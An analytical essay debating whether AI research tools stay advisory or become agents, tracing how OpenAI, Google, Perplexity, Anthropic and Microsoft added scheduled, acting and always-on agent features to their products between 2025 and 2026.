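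Drexler's argument only partly defends advisory AI, since a service that drives a car takes outside actions. A product that orders groceries with the customer's approval, or every Monday without it, would also fit his model. The argument applies mainly to the open-ended version of step 5 on the five-step scale, in which the system decides which tasks to take up. Companies could follow the model and still replace many of their report writers with products that act.

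Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority under competition unless someone forces them out. He agrees with Gwern that AI will take control where speed is critical, as in missile defense or financial trading, but argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear standards of success. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options, and a person in a hurry can scan the list and make a "gut choice". People can also decide in advance how a system should respond to events. US nuclear strategy, for example, took shape over decades but allows for a very fast counterstrike.

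Much everyday research falls between these extremes. Choosing a hotel is not urgent, but many people wouldn't insist on doing it themselves, and we can't tell from Drexler's distinction whether they will choose one themselves. Customers also have to make separate services work together. Drexler answers that another service can coordinate them through a seamless interface, but a customer might find that service hard to tell apart from a general agent. Language models have narrowed the difference further, because one model can now do many jobs that once seemed to need separate systems. Drexler also thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want AGI to happen.

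### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent proposal for a powerful AI that doesn't act. The design, called "Scientist AI", has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, favoring simple theories that predict well. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities, weighting each theory by how likely it is.

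The design treats a written claim as something to explain rather than repeat. If many websites say that a supplement improves memory, the system would consider different explanations, such as that the supplement might work or that the writers might be selling it, and then estimate the probability that the claim is true. This would be valuable in a research tool, where a confident report based on bad sources can mislead the reader.

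Bengio and colleagues try to keep the system from becoming an agent by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. They note that someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. For example, someone with bad intentions could keep asking what to do next to reach a goal and report back after each action.

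An ordinary deep research product already works much like this, since it uses what it has found to choose its next search. By Bengio and colleagues' standard, even a product that only writes reports has an important feature of an agent. A Scientist AI could recommend searches or experiments for people to carry out, but this would bring back the delays that deep research removed. If a separate program carried them out instead, the combination would start to look like an agent. Models did much better on BrowseComp when they could search repeatedly, so a strict ban on this kind of loop could greatly reduce performance.

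Bengio and colleagues largely agree with Gwern about commercial pressure. They write that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio said of AI agents at Davos the year before, "That's where they can make the fast buck," and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". Bengio and colleagues hope governments would find it easier to agree on rules if a safer kind of AI could provide many of the same benefits. They argue for choosing advisory AI despite the market, but they don't predict that the market will choose it.

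Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says its purpose is to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives". According to The Logic, one person at LawZero said the team would open champagne if everyone else's models became safe and nobody bought its product as a result.

The most likely customers for advisory AI may be companies that use agents. The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is above a limit that people have set. Demand for it would grow as agents spread, so this kind of advisory AI could do well even if Gwern is right. But it would also take over some of the approval decisions that people make now. LawZero is also researching ways to extend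 the predictor into agentic systems, which its formal safety case for the predictor does not by itself cover. The proposal does not explain who would pay for a Scientist AI that only answers questions when a competing product would also do the work.

### When the reader is the customer

Another argument, unlike these, is specifically about research, and it challenges Gwern's description of people as a slow step. People often ask for research because they have to make a decision and answer for it afterward. The report is useful to them only once they have read it, weighed it and made up their minds. On this view, it is a mistake to treat reading time as a delay, because the reader is the customer. Drexler makes a similar point about engineering design, where he calls human oversight "a source of value" because the purpose is to find out what people want and give it to them.

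The argument is right about some of the time people spend on a report, but not all of it. Someone who reads for an hour might spend part of it understanding the issue, part of it checking citations and part of it placing an order. They wanted to understand the issue. They check citations because the AI is unreliable, and would presumably be happy to do less of this as it improves. Placing the order is a chore that an agent could do for them.

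If the reader could have written down beforehand what they would do in response to each possible finding, the system could follow those instructions without them. But if they need to see the findings to work out what they want, reading the report is part of making the decision. Three invented examples show how much decisions vary in this respect.

Suppose a bakery owner wants to leave a lease two years early, and a lawyer uses AI to write a memo on whether the contract allows it. The lawyer has to judge how a court might read an ambiguous clause, explain the risk to the owner and defend that view if the landlord disagrees. The lawyer can't do this well without understanding the memo. But the owner is the final customer, and pays for the time the lawyer spends reading. Once they have decided what to do, an agent could also send the notice and track the deadline. So the lawyer has a reason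 to stay involved, but that doesn't give the vendor a reason to limit its product to writing memos.

The argument works better for a doctor who asks for a summary of the evidence on blood thinners for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and weak kidneys. The summary can show how much each drug reduced strokes and increased bleeding in trials. It can't settle the decision, because the doctor may know that the patient often falls, and the patient may fear a stroke much more than a bleed. The patient may not know how they feel about that trade-off until they see the numbers. Drexler counts human oversight of clinical treatment as part of the task, apart from the rules that require it. Even in medicine, though, people hand over decisions when the goal is clear and the adjustments are frequent. Automated insulin pumps change a patient's dose every few minutes without anyone approving each change.

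The argument fails for a weekly price check. Someone has decided to buy a particular washing machine if the price falls below $600, and every Monday an AI tool sends them the lowest price it can find. They made their decision when they set the limit, so having to read the report only adds a risk of missing the sale. An agent with permission to buy would serve them better, as long as it could tell a new machine from a damaged one and a real store from a fake one. An appliance store owner who wants to know why a competitor keeps cutting prices might still find the same report worth reading. Whether someone needs to read the report depends on whether they have already decided what to do, so we can't judge that from the subject of the research alone.

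These examples also show that a product can keep a person involved without remaining advisory. The lawyer and the doctor both have good reasons to read before deciding, but either might want the same software to carry out the decision afterward. Anyone arguing that advice-only products will last needs a further reason for customers to keep advice and action separate. Safety could be one, since a tool that only advises can't send anything by mistake. Another is that many people already have an easy way to act on advice and would gain little from an agent.

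### Where the two cases part

Both sides expect companies to build agents, so part of their disagreement is about why. If Gwern is right, vendors added outside actions because customers wanted finished tasks and rivals were ready to provide them. The report should then become one stage in a longer job. If Barak is right about specialization, vendors should keep improving reports as separate products even after they start selling agents.

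Users' choices should be better evidence. If advisory AI is going to keep its place, people should keep asking for reports even when an agent is just as easy to use, especially for decisions they couldn't have settled in advance. Handing price checks and errands to agents would weaken the case only slightly. It would be much weaker if people also stopped reading research on their health, careers or business strategy and let agents act on it instead.

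The two sides also disagree about whether people are the slow step in research. The time between a report's arrival and a decision may include understanding the findings, checking them, carrying out the decision and being busy with something else, so its length doesn't settle the question. Gwern's argument applies to checking findings and carrying out decisions, but it is much weaker if most of the time goes into understanding the findings.

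Gwern expects people to gradually stop requiring human approval as AI gets better, and Karnofsky's view also allows for this once people trust a system. But Drexler expects people to keep requiring approval for important decisions with unclear standards of success, even when the AI's advice is excellent.

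## How OpenAI extended deep research into agents, 2025–2026

Between January 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI released products at every step of the five-step scale, so its releases are a good first test of the predictions about tools and agents. It released them out of sequence, with its first scheduled product and its first agent that could place orders both coming out shortly before deep research.

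| Product | Released | Step | What it added | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | January 2025 | 4, messages only | Starts work at a set time | Available as scheduled tasks |
| Operator | January 2025 | 3 | Fills in forms and places orders on websites | Merged into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 1 | Writes long reports with citations | Available |
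| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 3 | Researches and acts in one run | Gone by mid-August 2026, replaced by ChatGPT Work |
| Pulse | September 2025 | 4, reports only | Chooses its own topics | Ended in mid-2026, replaced by scheduled tasks |
| Atlas | October 2025 | 2 and 3 | Works inside the user's everyday browser | Retired in August 2026 |
| Workspace agents | April 2026 | 4 | Work for a whole team and update its records | Available |
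| ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | 3 and 4 | Spends hours on a project and responds to events in apps | Available |
| Dots | September 2026 | 5 | Keep working on a goal and look for things to do | Available, on the Plus plan since December 2 |

### Three products with separate jobs

Tasks let people schedule ChatGPT to do something once or repeatedly. For example, a subscriber could ask for a news summary every morning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date the beta to January 14, 2025. Tasks belongs on step 4 because it started work on a schedule, but it only sent the user a message, so it changed nothing for anyone else.

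Operator followed nine days later for US subscribers to Pro, a more expensive plan than the standard Plus. It viewed web pages through screenshots and could type, click and scroll, so it could order groceries or book a campsite. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained it to hand the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It was also supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email. Operator is therefore on step 3, because it could find groceries and fill the cart, but the user still had to log in, enter a card number and approve the order.

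Deep research, released in February, is on step 1. At first it could read only the public web and files the user uploaded. In May, OpenAI connected it to GitHub, SharePoint and Dropbox, which store code and documents. In June, the company announced connections to more apps, including Gmail and Google Calendar, and let customers build connections to their own systems. A consultant could now get a report that combined a client's files with material from the web, but deep research couldn't edit the files.

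### Why OpenAI merged Operator and deep research

In early 2025, someone planning a camping trip needed two OpenAI products, deep research to compare campsites and Operator to book one. In between, the person had to read the report, choose a site and give Operator the site's name and the dates. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, could do both jobs in one run.

OpenAI said it merged the two products because deep research couldn't interact with websites or read pages behind a login, while Operator couldn't analyze a subject in depth or write a detailed report. OpenAI had also noticed that many Operator requests were better suited to deep research.

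Both limits on deep research concern reading. For example, someone who wants to know what a blood test costs under their insurance may have to log in to the insurer's website and enter the name of the test to see the price. An AI needs to control a browser to find that price, but it doesn't need permission to buy anything. This part of OpenAI's explanation therefore supports Gwern's argument that acting helps a system find better answers, but it isn't evidence that people want AI to finish the job for them.

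OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to complete tasks as well as do research. One of its launch examples was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI chose to sell research and errands as one product, though it could have given deep research a browser and tried to block purchases.

OpenAI's remark about Operator better supports the other side of the dispute, because it shows that people who had an AI that could act often asked it for research. OpenAI didn't say how many requests this involved, and Operator's first users, who all paid for Pro, were hardly typical. Some may have picked the wrong product, or stopped giving Operator errands because it handled them badly. Still, many of these users seem to have wanted an answer even though they had an agent that could do tasks for them.

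The merger meant that users no longer had to take a choice they had made in one product and enter it in the other. It also made reading the report optional, which matters more for the dispute. Users previously had to read enough to choose a campsite before they could book it, but ChatGPT agent let them ask for a suitable site and approve the booking without looking at the comparison.

The user still had to log in and approve purchases. At launch, the agent could only read connected apps such as Gmail. Before it could do anything else in Gmail, the user had to log in to the Gmail website through the agent's browser.

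Users could set a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday, so ChatGPT agent also reached step 4. But Plus subscribers got only 40 requests a month. Scheduled runs counted toward that limit, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, so a single daily task would have used about three-quarters of it.

OpenAI closed the separate website for Operator, its acting product, some weeks after the merger. It kept deep research, its advisory product, as a separate menu option for people who preferred more detailed answers, even if they took longer.

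### Pulse, Atlas and buying from a chat

With Tasks, a person still had to decide what to ask. Pulse, which OpenAI released to Pro subscribers on September 25, 2025, chose topics itself based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback. It researched them each night and delivered short summaries the next morning. Users could rate the summaries or request a topic for the next day.

Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that Pulse was meant to help people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Thinking of the question is a human step that is easy to overlook, because people don't notice a delay before they have requested anything. But a system that chooses the question can also choose a useless one, and OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already completed.

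Pulse is hard to place on the scale because it was quite autonomous but still advisory. It started on a schedule, like other step 4 products, and picked its own tasks, like a step 5 agent, but it only produced reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* describes a short daily list that disappeared after a day unless the user saved an item or asked a follow-up question.

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser, where users had to log in to each site again. Atlas brought the agent into the browser where people already had their open tabs and saved passwords, so it could do roughly the same things with less setup.

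Over the same period, ordinary ChatGPT conversations gained the ability to take actions outside the chat. From September 29, 2025, US users could buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat by tapping a button and confirming the shipping and payment details. By June 2026, ChatGPT could also draft an email in a chat and send it through Gmail or Outlook once the user chose to. These features suit people who want to make decisions themselves but don't want the work of carrying them out. They also leave less for an agent to add, since users can already act on ChatGPT's advice with little effort.

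### Agents for teams and longer projects

Workspace agents, released on April 22, 2026, were OpenAI's first product in this series for teams rather than individuals. A team describes a routine job, and ChatGPT helps turn it into an agent that runs on a schedule or responds to requests in the messaging app Slack. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) is an agent that collects product feedback from Slack, support channels and public forums and turns it into tickets for staff. Another researches potential customers, drafts emails to them and updates sales records.

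These agents removed some of the work of passing information between colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe a later change that can also reduce prompting by letting an agent answer relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread after someone has mentioned it once. The agent's builder can turn this off, and can also make the agent ask before sensitive steps such as sending an email.

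Some of OpenAI's example agents still mostly did research. One investigates a supplier's finances, reputation and exposure to sanctions, then writes a report. An employee of the software company Rippling said that an agent there researches customer accounts and posts briefs on possible deals, replacing five to six hours of each salesperson's work a week. Somebody still has to read the briefs and talk to the customer. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its announcement, so the time savings are probably larger than average.

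ChatGPT Work, released on July 9, 2026, is for individuals as well as companies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that can work on a project for hours and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It uses technology from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Unlike ChatGPT agent at its launch, it can act through connected apps, and on a desktop computer it can use the user's own files and programs.

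It can also start without a request when an event, such as a new message, triggers it. In one of OpenAI's examples, it uses new Slack and Microsoft Teams messages to update documents or slides, then shares the important changes with the team. On August 25, OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. If a task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action.

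Many scheduled tasks are still much simpler. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* suggests "Let me know when my package is delivered." This saves a person from checking a tracking page, but the AI only reads and reports. Since June 2026, monitoring tasks can also stay silent unless they find something worth reporting. People then don't have to read a daily report to learn that nothing has happened, but they do have to trust the system to select what matters.

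### What OpenAI withdrew

On June 17, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was ending Pulse, the first of these tools it discontinued that year, and gave Pro subscribers 14 more days of access. It suggested that they ask ChatGPT to schedule a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats. The replacement could do similar research, but users had to know they wanted a briefing and ask for it, which was part of the work Pulse had removed.

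On July 9, the day it introduced ChatGPT Work, OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would stop working on August 9. It said it was moving Atlas's agent abilities into ChatGPT and Codex. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* gave the same shutdown date, which came from James Sun, who had worked on Atlas. By November, the index of OpenAI's help pages, *ChatGPT*, listed only instructions for dealing with the browser's retirement for Atlas.

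OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent in a much less orderly way, with no entry in its release notes. The notes still listed agent mode as a working feature on June 4, 2026, but by mid-August its help page listed it as "no longer available" and directed users to ChatGPT Work. The withdrawal probably came after ChatGPT Work's release on July 9, since users who lost agent mode were soon comparing the two.

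Agent mode disappeared from some subscribers' menus. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Bradleycooper asked why a paid feature had disappeared without notice. A support representative replied that the company was investigating and suggested typing "@agent" instead. The user who started the thread later found that the option reappeared in a narrow browser window. Users later reported that neither workaround worked.

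At first, ChatGPT Work also lacked an important feature of ChatGPT agent, the product it replaced, because it couldn't access pages behind a login. A user in *Agent mode menu disappeared* found that it could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site required a login. Such access had been one of OpenAI's main reasons for building ChatGPT agent. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT Work's browser on web and mobile on August 25, over a week after declaring on the help page that ChatGPT agent was gone.

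These withdrawals are weak evidence against the prediction that companies would add agent features and keep them. OpenAI named a successor each time, and most of the abilities survived or came back within weeks. The company hasn't said how many people used the products it dropped, so low demand may have contributed. The forum complaints show that at least a few subscribers valued agent mode, including one who planned to switch to a rival that had it, but unhappy customers are the most likely to post.

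Of OpenAI's 2025 products, Pulse lasted about nine months, Atlas almost ten and ChatGPT agent about a year. OpenAI has substantially redesigned deep research and scheduled tasks but still offers both. These two each do one fairly simple thing, while OpenAI has repeatedly rebuilt the products that combine research with action.

### How dots start work

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, its first always-on agents in ChatGPT. A user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot then works out the steps, using its own browser and a computer in OpenAI's cloud. It keeps working between conversations and returns to the user when something needs their attention or permission, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*.

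At first, only Pro subscribers and some business customers could use dots. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that this was because dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. On December 2, OpenAI added dots to the Plus plan at no extra cost, which it said more efficient models had made possible. According to Mediasat, Plus costs $20 a month and its subscribers can use dots worldwide. The cost of running an always-on agent therefore delayed its wider release, even though the product was ready.

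A dot can start work when the user asks, on a schedule, such as checking the user's calendar every morning, or in response to an event in a connected app. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes OpenAI's example of a dot that starts investigating a software bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack, without anyone having to assign the work.

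Dots can also look for useful information without being asked, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". According to an OpenAI help page quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes during this research. Its research tools can't directly message other people, change content in connected apps or control a browser or computer. Users can adjust many of a dot's permissions through settings called Custom Rules, but can't use them to lift this restriction. Scheduled checks follow different rules.

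OpenAI has thus separated gathering information from taking outside actions, most strictly when the AI starts work by itself. Proactive research is closer to deep research than to Operator in what it may change. It differs from deep research in that the dot, like Pulse, chooses when to look and what to look for.

However, the read-only restriction applies to the research and not necessarily to what the dot does next. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that someone forgot to send an invoice and prepares it for approval. The dot needs only read access to notice the problem, but sending the invoice is an outside action, which falls under the dot's ordinary safety checks and Custom Rules. Those rules can let a dot take some kinds of action without asking. If a user had allowed it to send routine invoices, it could presumably find an unsent one in the background and send it. The read-only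 limit would still protect the user from a dot that edited files during its research.

On October 28, OpenAI also began letting Pro subscribers in the US exchange text messages with their dots, which can send unprompted updates but can't text anyone else. These updates leave the decision to the user and may even add to their work, since they have to read each one.

When dots launched, disconnecting an app stopped a dot from reading anything new there but didn't erase what the dot had already saved. Users couldn't view or edit individual memories, but they could reset the dot and delete everything.

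### Deep research is still a report writer

Deep research remained a separate mode alongside these products. It still turns a proposed plan into a cited report. OpenAI's help index in November 2026 listed it separately from ChatGPT Work and dots.

OpenAI also still bars deep research from changing anything in connected apps. This is a product choice rather than a technical necessity, since in March 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT new write abilities in apps such as Notion and Dropbox, where the apps supported them. A person might be able to have ChatGPT update a Notion page in a chat, but a deep research run can only read it.

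While OpenAI was designing agents that needed less involvement from users, it also gave users more ways to take part in deep research. An update on February 10, 2026 let them edit the research plan and limit the search to particular websites. The company removed the older version on March 26.

This pattern fits Barak's idea of specialization fairly well, because OpenAI kept improving its report writer after it began selling agents. But keeping a separate mode costs OpenAI little when the same models also power other products, so the mode's survival doesn't prove that many people want it. ChatGPT Work can also research a market and write a report. People who give up deep research aren't necessarily moving to agents, because ordinary chat has improved as well. OpenAI advertised better web research as a benefit of the GPT-5.4 Thinking model in March 2026.

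### Which human steps disappeared

Several of OpenAI's additions only increased what the AI could read. Connecting deep research to Gmail or SharePoint saved people from finding and uploading files, but they still had to request the report, read it and act on it. Website logins only partly fit this description, because ChatGPT Work can use the same login to look up the price of a blood test on an insurer's website or to take an outside action, such as booking an appointment.

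With scheduled tasks and event triggers, people no longer had to remember a recurring request or watch for a change. With Pulse and dots, they no longer had to think of the question. These products made AI more autonomous in how it starts work, but much of what they do is still advisory. A morning briefing, for example, can run automatically every day without changing anything outside the conversation. The success of these products would therefore be weak evidence that AI that acts is replacing AI that advises.

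Operator, ChatGPT agent, workspace agents and ChatGPT Work could take over the user's final steps, such as filling in a form, updating a sales record or sending the result to a colleague. Gwern's prediction applies most directly to these abilities. OpenAI has kept extending them for almost two years, although it has withdrawn several of the products that introduced them.

Users also have less to do when an agent needs to log in or pay. In January 2025, an Operator user had to take over the browser to log in and to enter a card number. By August 2026, ChatGPT Work could stay logged in to some websites for future tasks. A dot can now, with permission, fill in a login from a password manager and pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for Plus and Pro subscribers in the US. The user still has to confirm every payment.

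## How Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and Microsoft extended their research products

OpenAI built several products that act, but kept deep research itself read-only. Google, Perplexity, Anthropic and Microsoft faced the same choice. All four released report writers between December 2024 and April 2025 and had announced always-on agents by the end of June 2026, but they differ in how much power to act they gave the research feature itself. This difference matters for the dispute because Gwern was right in a fairly literal sense if report writers turned into agents, while separate agents that use the report writer would look more like Barak's specialization.

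### Google

Google released Deep Research, the first of these report-writing tools, on December 11, 2024. Citron (2024), who managed the Gemini chatbot, described it in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* as a tool that draws up a plan, waits for the user to revise or approve it, then searches for a few minutes and writes a report with links. Citron added that as Gemini improved, it could "act on your behalf to get even more done". On the same day, as Silicon Republic reported, Google announced a separate prototype, Project Mariner, that could click and type in the Chrome browser.

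Google followed with scheduled actions on June 6, 2025. Despite the name, the examples in *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) all end in a message to the user, such as a morning summary of unread emails or five blog ideas every Monday. In November 2025, Google released Gemini Agent to US subscribers on Ultra, its most expensive plan. It could find and book a rental car using trip details from the user's email, and it asked before buying anything or sending a message. Its tools included Deep Research, a browser and Google's office apps, so it could use a research report as one step in a larger task.

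A month later, Google let other companies build Deep Research into their own software. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, wrote that financial firms were using it for the early stages of due diligence, the checks investors make before a deal. Deep Research can return its findings in a structured format, so another program may process a report before a person reads it.

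This version also made human review of the plan optional. *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* (Schmid, 2026) lists plan review among the features that Google added in April 2026. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the agent starts work immediately unless the developer turns on plan review. Developers can also connect the agent to outside tools. Google's example tool only reads a server's status, but other tools could make changes, so whether the agent can change anything depends on which tools the developer allows.

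Google announced Gemini Spark, its first always-on agent, on May 19, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026). It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes a shift from an assistant that answers questions to a partner that "does real work on your behalf". Spark asks before it spends money or sends an email.

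The example prompts in Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for Australian subscribers, are more modest than the description. They cover six kinds of user, and none has Spark send or buy anything. Spark adds flights to a traveler's spreadsheet, puts weekend events in a calendar and drafts emails for the user to review. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark gained connections to the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable on July 1, and the ability to edit shared documents on July 14.

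Spark's place on step 5 of the scale is also debatable. dsebastien (2026) points out in *Gemini Spark*, a detailed set of personal notes, that Spark acts mostly on schedules and triggers the user sets, and that Google doesn't describe it as constantly looking through apps for things to do. On that reading, Spark is a capable step 4 product that runs around the clock.

### Perplexity

Perplexity, a startup known for its AI search engine, released a report-writing tool in February 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI did. Like Google, it called the product Deep Research. Later that year it let subscribers schedule searches.

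Perplexity added the ability to act by building a browser, Comet, which it released in July 2025. The browser's assistant can read the user's open tabs, click through websites and do tasks such as sending an email or booking a table. Someone comparing commuter bikes could ask for a summary of the reviews and then have the same assistant place the order. Comet was at first available mainly to subscribers paying $200 a month, but Perplexity made it free in October.

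In February 2026, Perplexity released Perplexity Computer. The user describes a result, such as a website or a market analysis, and the system divides the task among several agents, which can work for hours or longer. These agents run on models from different companies. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the main reasoning, while Google's Gemini handled deep research. In March, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, an always-on version that runs on a Mac and can use the owner's files and apps.

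Deep Research still produces reports. In Perplexity Computer, however, research is one of the jobs the system delegates, and the findings can go into a spreadsheet or website without anyone reading them first.

### Anthropic

Anthropic released Research, its report-writing tool, on April 15, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic adds research tool, Google Workspace integration to Claude* (2025). The tool searches the web and, with permission, the user's Gmail, calendar and Google documents, then gives an answer with citations. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* said it would help people "make decisions and take action faster", so users would still take the action themselves.

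Soon afterward, Anthropic extended Research to any application the user connects to its chatbot, Claude. Some of these connections can create, change or delete data as well as read it. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Research can use the connected tools "automatically without further approval", and users should disable any that can write to other applications. An earlier version of the page from May 2025, *About integrations using remote MCP*, gives the same advice.

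If a manager connects a project tracker, leaves its write tools on and asks Research why a launch is late, Claude could in principle move a deadline or close a task while it investigates. OpenAI prevents this by barring deep research from write actions, while Anthropic leaves it to users to turn them off. Research's ability to act is apparently a side effect of how Anthropic connects apps rather than an intended use. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* still describes Research as a feature for searching and answering.

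Anthropic put the abilities it did want to sell into other products. On August 26, 2025, according to its *Release notes*, it released a Chrome extension that lets Claude read, click and navigate websites. The extension was first limited to 1,000 testers and opened to all paying subscribers in December. In November, Anthropic added scheduled tasks and an option called "Follow a plan", in which the user approves a plan once and Claude carries it out without asking again. Gwern's argument predicts this kind of loosening, which came only three months after the extension's release.

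Anthropic released Cowork, which works on the user's files, as a preview on January 12, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) gives the example of turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Cowork gained scheduled tasks in February and control of the user's computer in March. In July, Anthropic moved it to the cloud so scheduled tasks could run with all of the user's devices off. On the same day, it let Claude send email and change calendar events in Microsoft 365 if an administrator had allowed it.

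Cowork also does research. Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork* lists "synthesized research" among the work it can finish while the user is away. According to Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app*, Cowork's broader scope allows more thorough research than ordinary chat. In September 2026, the company began making Cowork's abilities available in every conversation, so that people no longer had to choose a mode and Claude would work out whether they were asking a question or assigning a task.

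Anthropic has two always-on products. Claude Tag, released in June 2026, works in a company's Slack channels. Colleagues can give it tasks, but it can also join conversations without being asked. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, one engineer suggests a cause for a bug, another posts evidence, and Claude starts investigating although neither mentioned Claude. Claude Duet, a waitlisted preview since October 21, does similar work for individuals. It watches their connected apps, sends a daily briefing and can make purchases.

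Duet asks before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes anything, and restrictions on trading securities and moving money between accounts apply even if the user approves, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* reported that Anthropic acknowledged Duet can misjudge urgency and is less good at personal errands such as booking tickets. The weakness at errands is notable because booking is one of the most common examples in advertisements for agents.

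### Microsoft

Microsoft announced Researcher in March 2025 as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Researcher used OpenAI's deep research model to write reports from the web and from a company's emails, files and meetings.

In October 2025, Microsoft began letting customers in its early-access program give Researcher a browser on a virtual machine. Researcher could then click through interactive pages and, once the user had logged in, read pages that an ordinary search can't reach. OpenAI had merged deep research with Operator for much the same reason. Because such a browser can also be used to place orders, Researcher came closer to being an agent than the other companies' report-writing tools did.

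Even so, Microsoft built a separate product for finishing tasks, Copilot Cowork, which it announced in March 2026. It became generally available in June, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). The user defines a task with several steps, and Cowork returns the completed result. Microsoft developed it with Anthropic, using the technology behind Claude Cowork.

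On June 2, Microsoft (2026) introduced Scout, an always-on agent for its office apps. Scout has its own identity and permissions in a company's systems, and the company can limit what Scout may do much as it would for an employee. Scout can keep working while the person it helps is busy with something else.

### Did the report writers become agents?

The table gives the month each company first released or announced each kind of product, including previews for small groups. The column for outside actions includes only products that companies offered for carrying out tasks.

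| Company | Report | Browsing with clicks | Outside actions | Scheduled runs | Always-on agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2024 (Deep Research) | December 2024 (Project Mariner) | November 2025 (Gemini Agent) | June 2025 (scheduled actions) | May 2026 (Gemini Spark) |
| Perplexity | February 2025 (Deep Research) | July 2025 (Comet) | July 2025 (Comet) | 2025 (Tasks) | March 2026 (Personal Computer) |
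| Anthropic | April 2025 (Research) | August 2025 (Chrome extension) | May 2025 (connected apps) | November 2025 (Chrome extension) | June 2026 (Claude Tag) |
| Microsoft | March 2025 (Researcher) | October 2025 (Researcher with computer use) | March 2026 (Copilot Cowork) | 2025 (scheduled prompts) | June 2026 (Scout) |

As predicted, companies have clearly added outside actions, schedules and always-on agents to their products. It is too early to say whether they will keep these features, since the always-on agents are less than a year old. Google came closest to a retreat when it renamed Spark to Task in October 2026, but the agent kept its abilities. dsebastien attributes the new name to beta users who kept asking for help finishing "tasks".

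The four companies' research products mostly remained report generators rather than becoming agents. Google's and Perplexity's still produce reports, and other products call on them for research. Anthropic's can also take actions if the user fails to turn off the settings that allow it. Only Microsoft deliberately gave its research product a tool that could also be used to take actions, and it still kept most actions outside that product.

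The new agents derive more from programming tools than from research products. Cowork is built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Copilot Cowork is built on Cowork's technology. Spark runs on Antigravity, the platform behind Google's own tools for programmers, and ChatGPT Work uses technology from Codex. A coding agent already has to edit files, run programs, detect its mistakes and try again, so a company that has one can apply it to spreadsheets and email.

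In practice, companies took agents that could already act and added research as one more skill, whereas Karnofsky's scheme suggests adding the power to act to an existing research tool. The result is much the same for the customer, because the report becomes optional either way, but a company can sell these agents without having to change or withdraw its report-writing tool.

We can't count these companies as four independent tests, because some of them use others' models. Microsoft used OpenAI's model for Researcher and Anthropic's technology for Copilot Cowork, and Perplexity Computer relies on models from Anthropic and Google. When one supplier's models get better at carrying out tasks, several companies' products do too.

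### Why the companies converged

These companies may all have built agents because people are too slow. They may also have copied each other, taken advantage of better models, or tried to secure a place in the browser and the office. These explanations could all be true. Better models best explain the timing, and copying explains why the products are so alike. Only the slowness of people explains why a tool that acts would be worth paying for, but this explanation has the least direct evidence.

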